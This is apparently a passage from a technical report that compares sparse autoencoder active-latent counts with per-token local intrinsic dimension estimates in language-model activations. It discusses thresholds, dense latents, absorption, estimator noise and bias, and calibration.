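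The resulting counts ranged from 1 to more than 80. The lowest came from the marker that opens every text, which Bussmann and colleagues interpret as the SAE using few latents where there is little information. But nothing precedes this marker, so its activation is the same every time, and identical points have a local dimension of 0, if an estimator returns a number at all. It is better to leave these tokens out, because they would add a cluster with a low count and a low dimension, which would raise the correlation regardless of how the two measures relate on ordinary tokens.

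A single threshold for all latents also assumes that stronger latents are more important. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe an "activation lottery" in which rare latents with extreme strengths crowd out weaker ones that may be more informative. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M that selected only from latents with high total strength across the batch. Two to three times as many latents were then active on more than a tenth of tokens, with comparable reconstruction. The selection rule therefore affects which latents are counted, even when the average count stays fixed. JumpReLU is less prone to this problem because it never compares one latent's strength with another's.

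### Long activations pass more thresholds

Any fixed threshold makes the count depend on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Suppose $b$ and all the $c_j$ are zero, and an activation gives six latents the pre-activations 6.0, 3.0, 1.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. If every threshold is 2, two latents are active. An activation in the same direction but twice as long gives 12.0, 6.0, 3.6, 2.4, 1.8 and 0.8, so four latents are active, although the mixture of parts is the same. A ReLU SAE behaves the same way if its $c_j$ are negative, because $c_j = -2$ works as a threshold of 2.

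Local dimension does not respond to length in this way. If a token's activation and all its neighbours doubled in length, the number of independent directions among them would stay the same. Differences in length can therefore hide a real relation between the two measures, or create a false one if long activations lie in high-dimensional regions.

Rescaling every activation to the same length before it enters the SAE removes the effect. Ayonrinde did this for GPT-2, after subtracting each activation's mean. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) divided each activation from a site without built-in normalisation by its own root mean square, which has the same result. Dividing all activations by one corpus-wide average does not help, because the second activation in the example would still be twice as long as the first.

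However, rescaling can lower the local dimension by one, because it removes variation in length. The dimension estimate should therefore use the same rescaled vectors as the SAE. If one component of an activation is extremely large, rescaling also shrinks all the others, and some of their latents may drop below the threshold. For an SAE trained on unscaled activations, the practical approach is to record each activation's length and control for it.

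### Choosing a count for each input

AdaptiveK and SoftSAE are the two designs that try to match the number of active latents to the input's complexity. Both keep the $k$ largest latents and choose a new $k$ for every input, but they choose it in different ways.

For AdaptiveK, Yao and colleagues first had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10 for complexity, on criteria such as vocabulary, syntax and the density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's components, to predict the rating from the activation of the text's last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. If $c$ is the predicted rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the number of latents is

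$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}}$$

The steepness $s$ controls how far the counts spread. In Pythia-160M, the counts ran from 103 on the simplest texts to 394 on the most complex, even though the stated maximum was 320.

The spread of the counts depends largely on the chosen steepness $s$. On Gemma-2-2B, the counts ran from 143 to 225 with $s = 2$ and from 58 to 315 with $s = 12$, but the explained variance was nearly the same (0.738 and 0.742). For a given probe, the steepness hardly affects a rank correlation, because the formula always gives a higher $k$ to a higher predicted rating.

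A correlation between AdaptiveK's count and local dimension would therefore show only that predicted text complexity correlates with local dimension. It would be little evidence about whether the number of parts in an activation matches its geometry. The ratings also describe whole texts rather than individual tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the count rises with position, from 267 at the 10th token to 290 at the 1,000th. Lubana and colleagues found that the dimension of activations rises with position too, so the count and the dimension could correlate for that reason alone.

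SoftSAE needs no ratings. Stępień and colleagues trained the SAE together with the small network that chooses $k$. A penalty applies when the average $k$ exceeds a budget, so the loss is lowest when extra latents go to the inputs where they reduce the reconstruction error most. Training uses a smooth version of the selection and switches to the hard version near the end. The count can't exceed twice the budget. This count suits the comparison better because it depends on the activation and how hard it is to reconstruct.

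Their evidence that the count follows complexity consists of examples and a masking experiment, not measurements of local dimension. Images of a single bird on a plain background got low counts, and cluttered images or images containing text got high ones. When they covered parts of complex images with black rectangles, the predicted count fell. It fell further when they blurred the images or filled in the background naturally, and they suggest this is because the network partly treats the sharp edges of a rectangle as information. For language, they show only examples, in which sentences that require more context and knowledge get higher counts. These results are consistent with the count following some kind of complexity, but they don't show that this complexity is local dimension.

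### What a variable count is worth

If some tokens need many more latents than others, an SAE that can use more latents on complex tokens and fewer on simple ones should reconstruct activations better with the same average number of active latents. Stępień and colleagues trained several SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so we can check this directly. The table gives the explained variance, with the measured average L0 in brackets.

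| Budget | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 (20) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.821 (18.0) |
| 40 | 0.857 (40) | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.846 (36.7) |
| 80 | 0.882 (80) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.874 (74.4) |
| 160 | 0.904 (160) | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.891 (152.7) |
| 320 | 0.927 (320) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.920 (302.4) |

At a budget of 80, SoftSAE explains less variance than TopK and BatchTopK. It also uses fewer latents than TopK, but that accounts for only about 0.003 of the 0.008 difference, judging by how TopK's explained variance rises with the budget. At 320, SoftSAE and BatchTopK use almost the same number of latents, and SoftSAE still explains 0.008 less variance. Learning the count with a separate network did not improve reconstruction here.

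BatchTopK's gain over TopK is probably real, but it is small. BatchTopK matches TopK at a budget of 80 with about 5% fewer latents, which by the same reckoning is worth about 0.002 of the variance. The threshold experiment in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* gives a similar figure. A BatchTopK SAE explained 0.0013 more of the variance with a constant threshold than with a fixed count per token. Bussmann and colleagues also found that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

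Yao and colleagues report a larger advantage for AdaptiveK, which had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at equal sparsity. But they trained every SAE on only 250,000 activations, while the standard benchmark SAEs they cite were trained on 2,000 times as many, so the ranking may not hold for fully trained SAEs.

Doubling the TopK budget from 80 to 160 raises the explained variance by only 0.022, so the last few dozen latents contribute little whichever tokens they are assigned to. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has allocated its latents correctly, and a small gain in it does not show that tokens hardly differ in complexity. A large part of the count also consists of latents with little effect on the reconstruction, which small changes in the selection rule can add or remove. Stępień and colleagues make the related criticism of BatchTopK that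 several latents may pass the threshold because they are redundant or noisy, in which case the variation in the count is incidental.

### The average L0 and the width of the dictionary

Using a low average L0 to remove these marginal latents can instead produce latents that mix several features. *Sparse but Wrong* describes SAEs trained on synthetic activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. With an average L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an average of 5, every latent contained pieces of several features that tended to occur together. The SAE with these mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same average L0, so training favours the mixed latents. With an average of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

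When latents are mixtures of features, the active count no longer counts features, and its relation to local dimension becomes hard to interpret. The correct average active count is unknown in real models, but two measures gave roughly the same estimate, about 200, in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One is how similar the decoder directions are to each other, since mixing the same features into many latents makes their directions more alike. The other is how well a few latents can detect known concepts. However, the similarity measure was nearly flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer. Many public SAEs have averages below 100. A single average may not suit every latent, since at an average of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

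An average of 200 active latents is far above the local dimension that Pedashenko and colleagues estimated, so the SAEs with the cleanest latents may also have the counts that exceed the dimension the most. The count and the dimension could still be rank-correlated, and bringing the two numbers closer together is not a good enough reason to pick a low average.

The width of the dictionary can also affect the active count. In BatchTopK, the average stays at $k$ at any width, so a wider dictionary can change only how the active latents are distributed over tokens. In an SAE with a penalty, a wider dictionary can also change the average. One cause is *splitting*, in which several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace a general latent in a narrower one. Splitting raises the count if several of the specific latents are active on the same token, but not if only one is. A fair comparison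 between widths therefore needs SAEs with similar measured averages.

### Latents that are active almost everywhere

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens. They studied the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, on Gemma 2 2B. In the SAE for layer 25, the model's last, they found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular initial letter. These were 20% of the dense latents in that SAE, which implies a total of about 105. Since each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, together they add more than 10 to the average active count.

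Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, like the two latents per axis in the thick shells. Such a pair adds about one to the count on most tokens and does little to distinguish one token from another.

Other dense latents are more troublesome because they respond to things that may also affect local dimension or surprisal. Some track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. If one of these is active late in a text, it raises the count there, and the count will correlate with anything else that changes with position. A pair in layer 25 closely tracks the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. In early layers, many dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.

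However, deleting dense latents from the count may not be right. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE had hardly any dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. So dense latents reflect directions that really exist in the activations, and these directions contribute to the local dimension of a neighbourhood if activations vary along them there. Deleting dense latents could therefore make the count agree less well with the dimension. The share of dense latents is fairly stable in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two layers, so a middle layer is safer for a first comparison.

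### When more detail means fewer latents

*Absorption* can lower the count on a token that has more properties. In Yao and colleagues' example, everything red is also coloured. An SAE may learn one latent for "red" and another for "colour except red", instead of a latent for "colour" in general. A red thing then activates one latent where two would describe it better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this happens because using one latent for a combination of properties needs fewer active latents than using a separate latent for each.

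An SAE has room for such combined latents only when the combinations occur often. Absorption may therefore lower the count most on common, predictable text, which would create a link between the count and surprisal that comes from the SAE rather than the language model. This conjecture is testable because absorption is easy to reduce. In experiments by Stępień and colleagues, the absorption score of TopK SAEs fell from 0.255 at a budget of 20 to 0.048 at 320. At a budget of 80, it was 0.159 for TopK and 0.015 for a Matryoshka SAE, a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that general latents remain alongside specific ones.

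Detail can also remove latents in ways other than absorption. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, placed nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun alone became inactive, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. This is surprising because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the noun to keep its latents and gain some for the colour.

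Most of the lost latents dropped below their thresholds at the noun without receiving a strongly negative pre-activation. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, this happened to about 80% of those that had been active in earlier layers. Absorption explains only part of the losses, since Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between latent directions is enough to explain them.

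They measured how many latents disappear, not whether the total rises or falls, but the losses are large enough to affect the total. If a noun has 50 active latents and loses 40% of them, the SAE has to activate 20 new ones to keep the count level. The active count can therefore stay the same or fall as a description becomes more specific. This is a problem for reading the count as the number of things an activation represents, regardless of how the count compares with local dimension.

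### What to report beside the raw count

A JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer is a sensible choice for a first test. Gemma Scope is convenient because its more than 400 SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). An SAE with a measured average of about 200 active latents per token is preferable to one with an average below 100. SoftSAE would be a useful addition because the comparison would test the reasoning behind its design.

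A study should report the raw count with its average and spread across tokens, the count without dense latents, and the number of active dense latents as a separate variable. If only that last number correlates with local dimension, position or entropy may explain the correlation.

The rank of the active decoder columns would correct the count for redundancy, but the exact rank is nearly useless for this. Two almost parallel columns still have a rank of 2, and any small difference between directions counts in full. A graded version works better. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$ and the columns have unit length, it is

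$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

$R$ is 2 for two perpendicular columns, about 1.5 for two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.6 (eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4), and 1 for two parallel or exactly opposite columns. $R$ never exceeds the exact rank.

An energy-weighted count deals with weak latents. It applies the same formula to the squared strengths:

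$$E = \frac{\left(\sum_j z_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j z_j^4}$$

If $k$ latents are equally strong, $E$ equals $k$. For the token with strengths 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1 from the start of this report, the active count is 3 but $E$ is only 1.3, and the weakest latent has almost no effect on $E$. $E$ is also less sensitive to the activation's length. In the threshold example, doubling the length raises the active count from 2 to 4, but $E$ only from 1.5 to 1.8. However, a single very strong latent can pull $E$ close to 1 no matter how many others are active, so it is worth computing $E$ both with and without dense latents.

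None of these versions removes latents that are active but constant across a token's neighbours. Those can be found only by comparing the token's latents with its neighbours' latents. Comparing the versions does, however, separate several explanations for a poor correlation. For example, if $R$ agrees with local dimension much better than the raw count does, redundant directions are a likely cause.

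Finally, the results need repeating across dictionary widths and random seeds, which set the starting point of training. Averages are fairly reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three JumpReLU SAEs for GPT-2 differed only in their seeds, and their average L0 values had a mean of 57.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. But two SAEs with the same average L0 can still give high counts to different tokens.

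The token-by-token correlation between two seeds' counts measures this disagreement and also limits how strongly either count can correlate with local dimension. Suppose each count is the sum of a part that all seeds share and noise that is independent from seed to seed. If the counts from two seeds correlate at $r$, neither can correlate with local dimension at more than $\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.49$, the limit is 0.7, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be close to the maximum. Averaging each token's count over several seeds reduces the noise and raises the limit.

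## Estimating the local dimension around a single token

The first decision in estimating a token's local dimension is which other activations to put in the point cloud.

### Choosing the point cloud

The estimate depends on which tokens are in the cloud. For example, the token might be a comma in a contract. If the cloud contains only the tokens of that contract, the comma's neighbours will mostly be the contract's other commas, and the estimate describes how activations vary within one text. If the cloud contains every comma in a large corpus, the neighbours all start from the same input embedding and differ only because of context, so the estimate counts the ways context can change a comma's activation. If the cloud is a random sample of all tokens in the corpus, the neighbours may be commas from other legal texts, semicolons, or anything else with a similar activation, and the estimate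 describes how activations in general vary around this one.

The same change to a text can raise or lower the estimated dimension, depending on which points form the cloud. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) built a separate cloud from the tokens of each of 2,244 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. They found that shuffling a text's tokens raised its dimension. They point out that earlier work, which built the cloud from the last tokens of many texts, found that shuffling lowered the dimension. The results may differ because shuffling makes the tokens within a text less alike but makes whole texts more alike, since one random sequence of words is much like another.

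Drawing neighbours from a corpus sample suits the comparison with active latent counts best, because the SAE also learned its dictionary from activations across a whole corpus. *Less is More* (2025) computes activations for a sample of texts, draws a random subsample of tokens, and finds each token's nearest neighbours within the subsample. One weakness of this method is that a comma's neighbours may nearly all be commas, while a rare surname's neighbours have to be mostly other words. Recording the share of each token's neighbours that are the same word would help, as would repeating the estimate for some common words using only occurrences of that word.

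Every token's cloud must have the same number of points, because the estimates depend on that number. The cloud should also exclude repeated passages. If two texts begin identically, a model that processes text from left to right gives them identical activations until they diverge. The distance between those activations is zero, and the formulas below divide by distances.

### The Levina–Bickel estimate

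Most estimators infer the dimension around a point from how quickly the number of neighbours inside a ball centred there grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius multiplies that number by 2 on a line, by 4 on a plane, and by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimate for a single point. Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and suppose that the density of points is constant out to the $k$-th neighbour. Each of the $k-1$ nearer neighbours then lies within a smaller distance $t$ with probability $(t/T_k)^m$. This makes the expected value of $\log(T_k/T_j)$, averaged over those neighbours, equal to $1/m$. The estimate is the inverse of the observed average:

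$$\hat{m}_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

The inverse of a noisy average is biased upward, and replacing $k-1$ with $k-2$ corrects this. Suppose the five nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. The four logarithms add up to 0.454, so the estimate is $4/0.454 = 8.8$ before the correction and $3/0.454 = 6.6$ after it. With $k = 20$, the correction lowers the estimate by only about 5%. It multiplies every token's estimate by the same factor, so it doesn't change rank correlations.

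The choice of $k$ matters more. In simulations, Levina and Bickel found that the estimate was far too high for the smallest values of $k$ and somewhat too low for large ones. They averaged the estimates for $k$ from 10 to 20. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the assumption of constant density held approximately out to about 20 neighbours in their clouds of 1,024 tokens.

### How noisy one token's estimate is

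If the density really is constant near the token, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{k-3}}$$

For a dimension of 12 and $k = 20$, the standard deviation of the estimate is $12/\sqrt{17}$, or about 2.9. The estimates are also skewed, with 95% of them between 7.6 and 18.9. If one token has a true dimension of 10 and another has 14, independent estimates with $k = 20$ put them in the wrong order about 15% of the time. This sampling noise is present even when every assumption holds, and it weakens any correlation with the active count.

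Using more neighbours reduces the noise. The standard deviation at dimension 12 falls to about 1.8 with $k = 50$ and 1.2 with $k = 100$. A larger neighbourhood is less local, but only slightly so in high dimensions. Going from 20 neighbours to 100 more than doubles the radius on a plane but increases it by only 14% in 12 dimensions. A large corpus sample can therefore probably support a $k$ of 50 or 100, although the density check needs repeating at those values. Rare words are the likely exception, because if a word occurs only 30 times in the cloud, most of its 100 nearest neighbours must be other words.

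Averaging over many tokens also reduces the noise, for example in a plot of mean local dimension against active count, but the type of average matters. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a refinement by MacKay and Ghahramani, which averages the inverses of the local estimates and then inverts the result. This is correct when all the points have the same dimension. But if half the tokens in a group have a dimension of 5 and half have 20, it gives 8, while their mean dimension is 12.5. The ordinary average of the corrected estimates is better here because the dimension may vary between tokens.

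### Why TwoNN fails for one token

TwoNN, probably the best-known estimator of this family, uses only the first two neighbours. For each of the $N$ points in a cloud, it takes the ratio $\mu_i$ of the second-neighbour distance to the first. Under constant local density, the probability that this ratio exceeds $t$ is $t^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. As *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the maximum likelihood estimate is then

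$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mu_i}$$

With thousands of points, the noise in the individual ratios averages out. With one token, $N = 1$ and the estimate is $1/\log\mu$, the same as the uncorrected Levina–Bickel estimate with $k = 2$. If the true dimension is 12, half of these estimates fall outside the range 8.7 to 42, and 5% fall outside about 3 to 474. The expected value is infinite because the two neighbours are sometimes almost equally far away. For this reason, Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, estimates dimensions for groups of up to 800 vectors rather than for single tokens.

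*Less is More* estimates the local dimension at each token by running TwoNN on the token's $L$ nearest neighbours. If the $L$ distance ratios were independent, 100 of them would give an error of about 10%. But the estimate describes the neighbourhood more than the token, and nearby tokens get similar values partly because they share neighbours.

TwoNN can also go wrong near the edge of the chosen group, because it looks for each point's nearest neighbours only inside the group and can miss closer points just outside. In a 12-dimensional ball, 72% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius, so most of the group is close to the edge. *Less is More* found the estimates sensitive to $L$ and to sample size, but stable enough under reasonable settings to compare datasets and models, which is an easier test than comparing individual tokens.

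GRIDE generalises TwoNN to the ratio of the distances to neighbours $n_2$ and $n_1$, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$. Viswanathan and colleagues give the density of this ratio:

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}\,B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant. GRIDE multiplies these densities over all points in the cloud and estimates $d$ as the value that maximises the product. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, GRIDE reduces to TwoNN.

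Larger $n_1$ and $n_2$ make a single ratio less erratic. For one token with $n_1 = 10$ and $n_2 = 20$, the error is roughly a third of the dimension. The Levina–Bickel estimate from the same 20 neighbours has an error of about a quarter, because it uses the distances to all of them rather than only the 10th and 20th. GRIDE is more useful for seeing how the dimension of a whole cloud changes with scale. Viswanathan and colleagues repeatedly doubled $n_2$ from 2 to 256 on one text and chose 4 based on the results.

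### Using more of the neighbourhood

Some estimators reduce the noise by using more than the distances from the central point. TLE (tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimation) applies maximum likelihood to the distances between all pairs of points in the neighbourhood. Twenty neighbours give 190 such distances, although they are far from independent.

ESS (expected simplex skewness) estimates dimension from angles. In its simplest form, it draws triangles with one corner at the centre of the neighbourhood and two at neighbours, and divides each triangle's area by the area it would have if the two edges at the centre were perpendicular. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so the average ratio rises with dimension. It is 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.79 in three, but 0.956 in twelve and 0.959 in thirteen, so consecutive dimensions are harder to tell apart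 when they are high.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran both methods with 10 and 20 neighbours per token, averaged the estimates over each text, and got results qualitatively similar to GRIDE's. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on the method, but it does not show that the methods rank individual tokens in the same order.

Volume growth gives both a curve and a dimension for each token. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, sort the distances from a token to all others and plot the logarithm of the number of tokens within each radius against the logarithm of the radius. The slope of this curve is the dimension. For example, if a 20% increase in radius raises the count from 10 to 90, the slope is about 12.

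The slope is fitted over a middle band of radii, because the smallest radii contain too few points (for GPT-2, the fit starts at the tenth) and at large radii curvature and other parts of the cloud interfere. The right band varied from curve to curve, so a fixed band will work poorly for some tokens. The advantage of this method is that a sharp bend in the curve shows when no single dimension describes a token's surroundings.

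The corrected Levina–Bickel estimate is the best choice for a first test on individual tokens. It has a known error, it was less noisy in Levina and Bickel's simulations than the two alternatives they compared it with, and repeating it with several values of $k$ shows whether the result depends on scale. TLE is a sensible second method because it uses the same neighbours differently.

### How many points a high dimension needs

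All these methods assume that the neighbours are close enough for the cloud around the token to look flat and evenly filled. In high dimensions, that takes an impossible number of points. Levina and Bickel start from the relation

$$\frac{k}{n} \approx f(x)\,V(m)\,T_k^{\,m}$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the cloud, $f(x)$ is the density at $x$, and $V(m)$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. Solving for $T_k$ shows that the distance to the nearest neighbours shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/m}$. The table gives this factor, which is approximately the nearest-neighbour distance as a fraction of the cloud's overall scale.

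| Dimension | 1,024 points | 1 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With a million activations, the nearest neighbours are reasonably close if the local dimension is 12. If the dimension is 60, the nearest neighbour is still almost as far away as a typical point, and reducing its distance to 0.32 times the typical distance would take $10^{30}$ activations, more than any corpus can provide.

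When the neighbourhood covers most of the cloud, the estimates are too low. Levina and Bickel found this with every method they compared, and they attribute it mainly to a shortage of points. Quemy found that the grouped version of TwoNN was accurate on synthetic data up to a dimension of about 15, but its estimates were increasingly too low above that. Methods that count linear directions also have a hard ceiling, because a token and its 20 nearest neighbours can span at most 20 dimensions.

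Even if a token with 64 or 200 active latents, as in the SAEs discussed earlier, had an equally high local dimension, the estimate would be far too low, and the token would appear below the diagonal in the plot of local dimension against active count. So we can't use estimates below the diagonal to confirm the rank bound or to rule out equality.

The bias affects a rank correlation less, because higher true dimensions can still give higher estimates. But it pushes the high estimates together while the noise remains, so tokens with true dimensions of 60 and 80 will be very hard to tell apart. The bias also depends on how the points are distributed, so two tokens with the same high dimension can get different estimates because one lies near the edge of the cloud.

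*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through all of them. The dimension belongs to the underlying shape, and we can estimate it only if we assume that the shape does not bend too sharply between the points. When the activation nearest to a token's own is far away, we can do little to check that assumption from the data.

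### Noise and scale

Noise, by contrast, makes estimates too high. Suppose the points lie close to a line but not exactly on it. At large scales the cloud is roughly one-dimensional, but at scales smaller than the noise, the points scatter in every direction.

Levina and Bickel estimated the dimension of five-dimensional data squeezed almost onto a line. With 100 points the data looked like a line, but 2,000 points filled out the space around it and gave a higher estimate. More data brings neighbours closer together, which reduces the bias from sparse sampling but makes the estimate more sensitive to small-scale noise.

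In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points placed on spheres with known dimensions from 1 to 8, in a 32-dimensional space with added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a shape with a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the paper's dimension estimates.

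Adly blames the small sample, curvature and the high dimension of the surrounding space. A rough calculation suggests that noise was the main cause, at least for the one-dimensional shape. Five hundred points on a circle of radius 1 are about 0.013 apart. If the noise applies to each of the 32 coordinates separately, it moves a typical point by about 0.28. A point's nearest neighbours are then mostly those with similar noise, so TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise.

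A language model has no measurement noise in this sense, since the same text gives the same activation apart from rounding, but it may have many weak directions of variation, which have the same effect. Once neighbours are close enough for a weak direction to matter, an estimator counts it just like a strong one, whereas an SAE may leave it in the reconstruction error. A useful check is to estimate the local dimension of both the activations $x$ and the reconstructions $\hat{x}$. If the estimate for $x$ is much higher, much of the extra variation lies in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The estimate for $\hat{x}$ is also the fairer test of the theory, because the rank bound applies to $\hat{x}$ rather than $x$.

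*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents a local measure that is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN. It uses the participation ratio, the formula for $R$ from the previous section applied to the variances along the cloud's principal directions. A direction with little variance adds only slightly to the ratio.

The ordinary participation ratio is much too low in small samples. With $P$ neighbours and a true value of $\gamma$, the estimate is about $1/(1/P + 1/\gamma)$ when the activation has many more components than either number. For example, 100 neighbours and a true value of 60 give an estimate of about 37.5. Chun and colleagues correct this bias and weight the points by location to get a local value. Their full correction for noise needs two recordings of the same inputs with independent noise, which a deterministic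 model cannot provide. The participation ratio is also a linear measure, so it overestimates the dimension where the neighbourhood is curved.

### Calibrating an estimator

If an estimator's bias were predictable, one could measure it on data of known dimension and remove it. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, build their method, L2N2, around this idea. For each point, they take the distances $R_k$ and $R_j$ to two of its neighbours and compute

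$$L_{k,j} = -\log\log\frac{R_k}{R_j}$$

They average this over the cloud to get $\bar{L}_{k,j}$, and the estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \exp\left(\alpha\,\bar{L}_{k,j} + \beta\right)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a straight-line fit to Gaussian samples of known dimension. Each sample size needs its own fit, which anyone can reuse. Ong and colleagues prove that $\bar{L}_{k,j}$ approaches $\log d$ plus a known constant as the number of points grows, for any distribution whose points lie on a smooth surface and whose density is neither zero nor infinite anywhere on that surface. On benchmark shapes, L2N2 matched or beat the best existing methods.

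This partly answers Levina and Bickel's 2004 objection to calibration, that the bias depends on the distribution of the points as well as their number. The theorem rules out that dependence only in the limit. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that, for finite samples, fitting to other distributions may give different constants, and they chose the Gaussian because it worked best. Convergence is slower in high dimensions, so they fit over a range of plausible dimensions, from 1 to 20 for the benchmarks and from 10 to 40 for most of the real data. A user therefore needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand. Ong and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to stratified spaces, where the dimension changes from place to place, but they have not proved it.

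L2N2 does not give a reliable estimate for a single token either. For one point and its first two neighbours, $L_{2,1}$ has a standard deviation of 1.28 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.6 in the dimension. L2N2 could replace TwoNN in the neighbourhood method of *Less is More*, with its constants fitted for the neighbourhood size used there.

Good results on benchmark shapes are also limited evidence about activations. Binnie and colleagues found that the best settings for one benchmark are often overfitted, so an estimator may do worse on data unlike the shapes used to tune it. Calibrating on synthetic activations that resemble the real ones is safer. For example, one could choose 10 decoder directions from the SAE, give them independently varying strengths, and add an error as large as the SAE's reconstruction error. Repeating this for 5, 20, 40 and 60 directions, with the same $n$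 and $k$ as in the real test, would show where the estimates stop rising. The method cannot distinguish between true dimensions beyond that point.

### Short vectors that inflate the estimate

A few unusual vectors can distort the estimates for thousands of others. Quemy found this in the input embedding tables of language models, where some vectors are much shorter than the rest and so lie close to the origin. Suppose that ordinary vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Any two of them are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, but each is only about 1 away from any vector near the origin. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary vector are then all short vectors at almost the same distance. The ratios of these distances are close to 1, so an estimator that uses them gives a very high dimension.

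Quemy removed the shortest 10% of vectors from eleven embedding tables. In eight of them, the average Levina–Bickel estimate with $k = 5$ fell by between 41% and 90%. Removing a random 10% raised the estimate slightly, as expected when points are sparser. With all vectors included, the estimate for the Pythia models rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Without the shortest vectors, it stayed between about 10 and 17 at every size.

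The effect on individual tokens was just as strong. With $k = 20$, the median estimate for GPT-2's tokens was 52, and 22% of the estimates were above 300. After Quemy removed the shortest vectors, the median fell to 24 and no estimate was above 300. Scaling every vector to the same length, without removing any, also gave a median of 24.

Quemy leaves for future work whether activations in later layers have a similar cluster. An easy test is to run the estimate on both raw and rescaled activations. Rescaling can itself remove one dimension, but a much larger drop would suggest that short vectors are inflating the raw estimate, and the rescaled estimate would then be the better one to use.

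### What varies in the embedding table

The discovery also changes how we should read the evidence that local dimension varies from token to token. Robinson and colleagues, whose work on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B appeared at the start of this report, measured volume growth around every token in four embedding tables, separately for small and large radii. The medians differ enormously:

| Model | Vector length (components) | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
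|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 108 | 5 |

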